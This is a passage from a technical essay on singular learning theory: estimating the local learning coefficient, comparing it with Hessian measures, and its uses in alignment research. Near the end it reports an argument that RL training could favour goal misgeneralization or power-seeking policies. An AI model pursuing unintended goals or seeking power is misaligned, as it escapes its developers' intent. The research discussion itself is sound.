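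This count carries information that the trace lacks. Ji and colleagues compared both with the effect of switching a component off. Changes in a component's Fisher trace from one checkpoint to the next correlated at 0.51 with changes in that effect. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect across the model, so the trace mostly followed a trend common to all components. The same replacement lowered the count's correlation from 0.40 to 0.13. λ̂ can therefore show more than a single Hessian statistic without showing more than the Hessian's full set of eigenvalues.

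In a small region, the quadratic part contributes relatively more to the estimate. For a fixed nβσ², halving σ reduces the leading higher-order correction to a quarter of its size. When Ji and colleagues raised σ to 40% of the typical weight, higher-order terms reached 9.5% of the estimate, but at that σ, all the samples stayed inside the region in only 18% of cases. Their result covers one model and one artificial task, and it does not measure the limit that defines λ. Still, it shows that researchers can't assume λ̂ for a large model reflects degeneracy the Hessian misses.

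### When the sampler leaves the neighborhood

Ordinary SGLD did not stay in the region when Ji and colleagues tested it on five components and the full model at four checkpoints. They ran two chains for each of the 24 combinations.

| Strength of the pull, γ | Median movement, relative to typical weight | Chains ending inside the region | Full model's average loss (1.38 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
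| 0.1 or less | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| 100 (standard) | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The losses are for the final checkpoint, and the standard setting uses the smaller step size and nβ = 636. With the weakest pull, the noise practically destroyed the model. For comparison, guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 10.8. With the standard pull, the gradient steps trained the model further on the small set of bracket strings, so the loss fell below its starting value and λ̂ became negative. Across the standard settings, this happened in 21 to 24 of the 24 combinations. The strongest pull kept the chains in place but overwhelmed the gradient, so the sampler was in effect adding Gaussian noise. The method then reduces to the PAC-Bayes measure and, for small noise, to the Hessian trace.

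The chains that drifted away still gave results that correlated with what the model had learned. Ji and colleagues tracked how well the distance to the last unclosed bracket, which the model needs for this task, could be read from its internal state. Over training, the SGLD result with the weakest pull had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure, and 0.60 after they removed the overall time trend. For the Fisher trace, the correlation was 0.38, and about zero without the trend. So the SGLD result did reflect something that local curvature did not, but it came from weights far outside the neighborhood that λ describes. It was also no better than the Fisher trace at predicting changes between adjacent checkpoints.

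These failures don't necessarily occur in smaller models. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once the pull was strong enough. They recommend checking the running estimate along each chain, which reveals the common problems. Too large a gradient term makes the estimate explode, too small a step size prevents it from settling, and too weak a pull lets the chain move to a better solution. Settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints.

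They also departed from the theoretical value of β. For their language model, they replaced n in the formula with the batch size of 100, which gives an nβ of about 22. The resulting λ̂ describes changes in loss of around 0.05 and above, a much coarser scale than the theoretical β would give for a million examples.

### Negative values and noisy losses

Negative estimates are possible because λ̂ assumes that the starting point is a minimum, which is often false in the middle of training. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the simplest case, a loss that is a straight slope with gradient g. The samples drift downhill, and the estimate is

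λ̂ = −(nβ)²σ²|g|²

This example has no curvature or degeneracy, so the negative number depends only on the slope and the settings. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that no theory explains why estimates away from a minimum often look sensible.

λ can also be estimated from the variance of the sampled losses, without using the starting loss. If the excess loss follows the distribution described above, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ. Shifting every loss by the same amount doesn't change the variance. But researchers usually evaluate each sample on a small batch of data, and random differences between batches add to the variance. These differences tend to cancel in an average, so they don't bias the ordinary λ̂ in the same way.

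Cai estimated this noise by evaluating each set of weights on several independent batches, then subtracted it. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five training runs, whereas the corrected variance dipped in the middle of training and then rose in all five. The correction does not remove the effect of slopes, which add (nβ)²σ²|g|² to the variance-based estimate instead of subtracting it.

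### Finite data and the limit

Even a perfect sampler would measure λ̂ at a finite n, whereas λ describes the limit of unlimited data. How much this matters depends on the network. One can calculate the effect for a tanh network that has 128 hidden units, no biases and input weights between −1 and 1, and that learns the zero function from normally distributed inputs. This network is similar to the one in the previous section.

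We can write the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under a normal distribution, so the loss is the sum of their squared coefficients. For tanh, the even-numbered coefficients are zero, and the square of the kth coefficient shrinks roughly like exp(−π√k). A coefficient whose square is far below 1/n has no noticeable effect on n times the loss, so the data can't constrain it. Each coefficient the data can constrain adds at most about ½ to λ̂. Ignoring constant factors, a million examples constrain only about ten coefficients, which limits λ̂ to about 5.

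λ for this network is well below 64, because the point where all the weights are zero is much more degenerate than a point where only the 128 output weights are zero. The budget calculation from the previous section gives a λ of about 5.65 at the all-zero point. The figure of 64 comes from requiring only the output weights to be zero, which leaves the input weights free to take any value and gives 128 conditions that contribute ½ each. If λ were 64, λ̂ could reach its limit only with about 10²² examples, and the singularity would have little to do with any value measured in practice.

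The correction weakens the objection considerably at this width, because there are enough relevant coefficients for λ̂ to be 5.65 at a few million examples. The objection is stronger for wider networks, since λ grows roughly as half the square root of the width. With 10,000 hidden units, λ is 50, and λ̂ can't reach it with fewer than about 10¹⁹ examples. At any realistic n, λ̂ would then grow with the amount of data instead of settling at λ, the exponent that defines the singularity. The count of curved directions in Pythia-1B similarly keeps growing with nβσ². In the deep linear networks, however, the estimates did match λ with practical amounts of data.

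The Hessian is still a poor guide to the tanh network because it is zero when all the weights are zero. All 256 weights would therefore count as free under a quadratic approximation, whereas λ̂ increases as more data makes finer differences from the zero function detectable.

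## What does the critique change for generalization and for alignment research?

In Bayesian learning, λ determines how quickly the error on new data shrinks as the training set grows, and the steepness of the curvature does not affect this rate. No comparable theorem covers networks trained with SGD. In experiments, networks with a low λ̂ tend to have good test accuracy, but some Hessian measures also correlate well with generalization. Alignment researchers hope to use the geometry of the loss to distinguish models that behave alike in tests, though their most practical result so far does not use λ.

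### What λ predicts in Bayesian learning

A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. Watanabe proved that if the model can represent the true distribution, the expected log loss of this average on new data is about λ/n above the lowest possible value, where n is the number of training examples and λ is measured at the most degenerate perfect solution. For λ = 50 and n = 10,000, the excess is 0.005, the same as for a regular model with 100 parameters.

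The λ/n follows from the free energy formula. The learner's probability for the next example is the evidence for n + 1 examples divided by the evidence for n, so the log loss on that example is the increase in F. On average, the misfit term contributes the lowest possible loss to this increase, and λ log n contributes about λ/n. The flatness term of the Laplace approximation, ½ log det H, does not change with n, so it contributes nothing. Even in a regular model, then, the leading term of the Bayesian error depends on the number of parameters and not on how sharp the minimum is.

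SGD predicts from the single setting of the weights where it ends, which may not be where the posterior concentrates. In the earlier example with a line of minima and a more degenerate point at the origin, gradient descent that starts near the line settles on the line, however much data there is. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also matters for SGD, but they say it is unknown whether its link with generalization holds outside Bayesian learning. They add that it is unclear whether one of the theory's technical conditions holds for real data, although it always holds when the model can represent the true distribution.

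### Low λ̂ and good test accuracy

Lau and colleagues looked for the link in ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They varied one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) were each associated with lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. A stronger penalty on large weights was also associated with lower λ̂. Most runs reached zero training loss, so the training losses of those networks did not differ.

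This is a correlation, and each setting might affect accuracy and λ̂ through separate mechanisms. The batch-size result also isn't evidence for λ̂ over curvature, since Keskar and colleagues had already found that smaller batches lead to flatter minima.

Grokking lets researchers compare λ̂ with generalization within a single training run. A network groks when it memorizes its training examples early and begins to generalize only much later. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds. The network fitted the training data almost at once. λ̂, computed from the training data alone, then rose to a peak and fell as accuracy on unseen sums climbed.

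The Hessian trace changed in the same way as λ̂ during the transition, so it would have worked equally well for detecting the transition. They diverged only after both accuracies had leveled off, when λ̂ kept falling but the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network was still becoming simpler while the loss grew steeper in the directions that mattered.

They also derived values of λ for both kinds of solution, but these do not predict the fall. With K hidden units and addition modulo p, their formula gives ½K(3p − 1) for a generalizing network and an upper limit of ½pK for a memorizing one. For the network above, that is 80,896 for generalizing and at most 27,136 for memorizing, the reverse of the measured order. The memorizing value leaves out the first layer's weights because it treats that layer as fixed. The generalizing value is a reference, not a lower limit,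 and a trained network can fall below it by using fewer distinct hidden units. The evidence that generalizing solutions have lower λ in this task is therefore the measured λ̂.

### A bound that covers SGD

Muta and Imaizumi prove a link between λ and generalization that does not assume Bayesian learning. It uses covering numbers, a standard tool for bounding the difference between training and test error. Take all weights within a distance δ of a minimum. Each setting gives a loss for every possible example, and the covering number at scale τ is the number of reference points needed to bring each of these loss functions within τ of one of them. The theorem states that this number is at most

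(1 + 2A/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ), for τ > Cδ²

where A and C are constants that depend on the model and the minimum. Fewer distinguishable functions leave less room for overfitting. For every setting of the weights in the neighborhood, including one that SGD found, it follows with high probability that

expected loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λAB/n) + Cδ² + η

where B is the largest possible loss there and η is a margin that one can reduce at the price of lower confidence.

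The theorem applies only when the model can represent the truth, the loss is analytic, and the minimum is a global minimum of the expected loss. The covering bound applies only at scales coarser than Cδ², so more data cannot remove that term. The guarantee is also loose. With λ = 50, n = 10,000 and both A and B equal to 1, the square-root term is 9.6, although no loss exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 92 million examples.

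The theorem also does not show that λ is better than the Hessian. The proof first obtains the covering bound with the Hessian rank as the exponent, then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is at least as large. At the minimum with the idle hidden unit in Muta and Imaizumi's linear network, the rank is 12 and 2λ is 14, so the Hessian gives the tighter bound.

### Low λ does not have to mean a simple function

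Another objection is that λ could explain which functions a network prefers without explaining why those functions are simple. Lau and colleagues credit this objection to Skalse's *My criticism of singular learning theory* (2023). A function has low λ when many nearby weights in a given architecture nearly reproduce it, so saying that the architecture is biased toward such functions is close to a tautology. The functions that generalize well are usually simple in a different sense, for instance that a short program can compute them.

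Lau and colleagues concede the point and give an example with one weight w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x)

Let f₁ be a simple function, such as the identity, and f₂ a complex one, such as a random lookup table. The model computes f₂ at w = 0. If f₂ is the target, the squared error near that point is proportional to w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where w⁸ changes in proportion to a small step in w. If f₁ is the target, the squared error is therefore quadratic in that step, and λ = 1/2. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1, then at an error tolerance of 10⁻⁴ the complex function occupies about 56% of the interval and the simple one about 0.13%.

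They reply that nobody builds networks this way. The weights of a real network define an algorithm, so they resemble source code more than a dial between two ready-made functions. Lau and colleagues therefore think that λ might track a more general kind of simplicity, but they offer this as a direction for research. The objection applies equally to Hessian flatness, which also depends on how an architecture turns weights into functions. It doesn't refute the argument about volume, but it means that a better measure of volume doesn't by itself explain why networks generalize.

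### A Hessian measure that predicts the gap

A more direct challenge to the critique comes from a Hessian measure that works. Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a soft rank for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty of ½α|w|² added to the loss:

soft rank = Tr(H(H + αI)⁻¹) = Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α)

A direction adds almost 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above α, and almost 0 if its curvature is far below. Under certain assumptions, the expected gap between test and training loss is about the soft rank divided by n, for large n and small α. In a regular model, this estimate approaches d/n as α goes to zero, which is the classical correction in the Akaike information criterion.

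The main assumption is that the model is calibrated, so that events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. The network's errors and confidence must also be uncorrelated with the derivatives of its outputs. For uncalibrated models, Shoham and colleagues multiply the soft rank by a factor that compares the model's actual error with its uncertainty. That factor is practically impossible to estimate from the training data of an overfitted network, which makes almost no errors on that data.

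Shoham and colleagues tested the measure on three small architectures and three image datasets, varying the amount of data, weight decay, batch size and learning rate. They computed each measure from training data, using the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian, and compared its ranking of the networks with their ranking by generalization gap.

| Measure | Kendall rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
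| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log determinant, with α as the cutoff | 0.82 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.84 means the soft rank orders about 92% of pairs of networks correctly. The results support the critique as it applies to the trace and the largest eigenvalue, but they contradict any claim that curvature cannot predict generalization.

The soft rank does not detect higher-order degeneracy, since it is zero for both w⁴ and w⁸. It can still work because weight decay adds curvature α in every direction, which makes the penalized loss quadratic near zero in both cases. In Bayesian terms, a fixed α corresponds to a prior that narrows as n grows. Singular learning theory instead keeps the prior fixed, so the data determine how far the posterior spreads in the degenerate directions.

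On a quadratic loss, λ̂ equals half the soft rank with α = γ/(nβ), where γ is the strength of the pull toward the trained weights. Any advantage of λ̂ over a well-chosen soft rank would therefore have to come from the loss's higher-order terms, which were tiny in Pythia-1B as long as the samples stayed close to the trained weights. Shoham and colleagues did not include λ̂ in their comparison.

### Telling apart models that behave alike

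Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and much of it relies on testing behavior. Two models can get the same test score for different reasons and then act differently in situations the test did not cover. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) hope that geometry can help, because they expect the way a model computes its answers to affect how the loss changes around the trained weights. Sampling nearby weights could then distinguish models that give the same outputs, and a shift in λ̂ during training could alert developers to an internal change before it affects behavior.

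If two models with the same architecture and loss have different values of λ, their loss landscapes differ locally. But models with the same λ can behave in opposite ways, so λ can't be used to identify a model's goal. Suppose one classifier learns to label requests as safe or unsafe, and another learns from the same data with the labels swapped. Flipping the sign of the output weights turns one loss landscape into the other, so corresponding solutions have the same λ even though they give opposite answers.

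### Stages in reinforcement learning

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the free energy formula to agents that learn from rewards. In place of the loss they use regret, the difference between the best possible expected reward and the reward that a policy earns. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. With n episodes of experience, their generalized posterior can prefer a worse but simpler policy if

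λ(better) − λ(worse) > (n / log n) × (extra regret of the worse policy)

One experiment tested the idea with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest its position was random. Training went through three stages, and λ̂ rose sharply at each transition.

| Stage | Policy | Mean λ̂ over 25 models |
|---|---|---|
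| 1 | Move up or left at random | 28.4 |
| 2 | Head for the top-left corner, taking any cheese on the way | 126.2 |
| 3 | Go straight to the cheese | 328.7 |

If these averages are the true λ and the second policy has 0.01 more regret than the third, the posterior would put more weight on the second until about 250,000 episodes.

Elliott and colleagues see this as a possible cause of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. A test with the cheese always in the corner could not distinguish the second policy from the third. They argue similarly that training might favor power-seeking even if it yields somewhat less reward, because gathering resources may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for every environment.

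In the third stage, λ̂ gradually fell in every run while the policy hardly changed, which suggests that λ̂ can detect differences that barely show in behavior. Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall to SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. The earlier jumps in λ̂ don't show this, because regret on the mixed episodes also dropped at each transition.

The theory depends on part of the critique. If every policy had λ = d/2, the log n terms would cancel and the trade-off would disappear at that order. But half the Hessian rank can also differ between policies, so the three stages do not require higher-order degeneracy. The experiment compares λ̂ with regret, not with curvature. How the posterior relates to SGD is also open in this setting.

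### Removing a bias from reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers and has learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reward models tend to favor long, heavily formatted answers, and Wang and colleagues apply the sampling method to this problem. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because "longer is better" is an easier rule to learn than real quality.

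To correct the bias, Wang and colleagues sampled weights around a trained reward model with 9 billion parameters. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they calculated a susceptibility, which estimates how the average loss on a benchmark would change if that pair counted more in training. It is the negative covariance, across the sampled weights, between the benchmark loss and the pair's loss relative to the average training loss. They then calculated how much each pair should count to produce the changes they wanted, and retrained the model.

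Two of the three splits in the RM-Bench benchmark are an easy one, where the better answer is also longer or more formatted, and a hard one, where the worse answer is longer or more formatted. One version of the method set targets for the three splits as a whole, and another set them separately for five types of task.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | 3 targets | 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
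| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, accuracy on the hard split rose by 14.2 points, but accuracy on easy questions about safe requests that a model should answer fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of this loss to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a full answer and the rejected one a much shorter refusal. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight cut the loss to 13.3 points without reducing the gain on the hard split. Being able to trace a side effect to particular data is useful in itself. The evidence for the gain is less independent than it looks, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure the result, and also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing settings.

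This method comes from singular learning theory, but it depends less on the critique of the Hessian than that origin suggests. It uses covariances rather than λ. Traditional influence functions, which also estimate the effect of single training examples, need the inverse of the Hessian. That inverse does not exist when an eigenvalue is zero, so people add a small constant to the eigenvalues. Sampling avoids the inverse, but if the loss is quadratic and the samples stay close to the trained weights, the covariance gives the same answer, up to scale, as an influence function with γ/(nβ) as the added constant. Wang and colleagues compare their result mainly with SteerRM, which suppresses formatting-related features while a model runs and gained up to 13.2 points on the hard split with another reward model. That comparison does not show whether a Hessian-based influence function would have removed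 the bias just as well.
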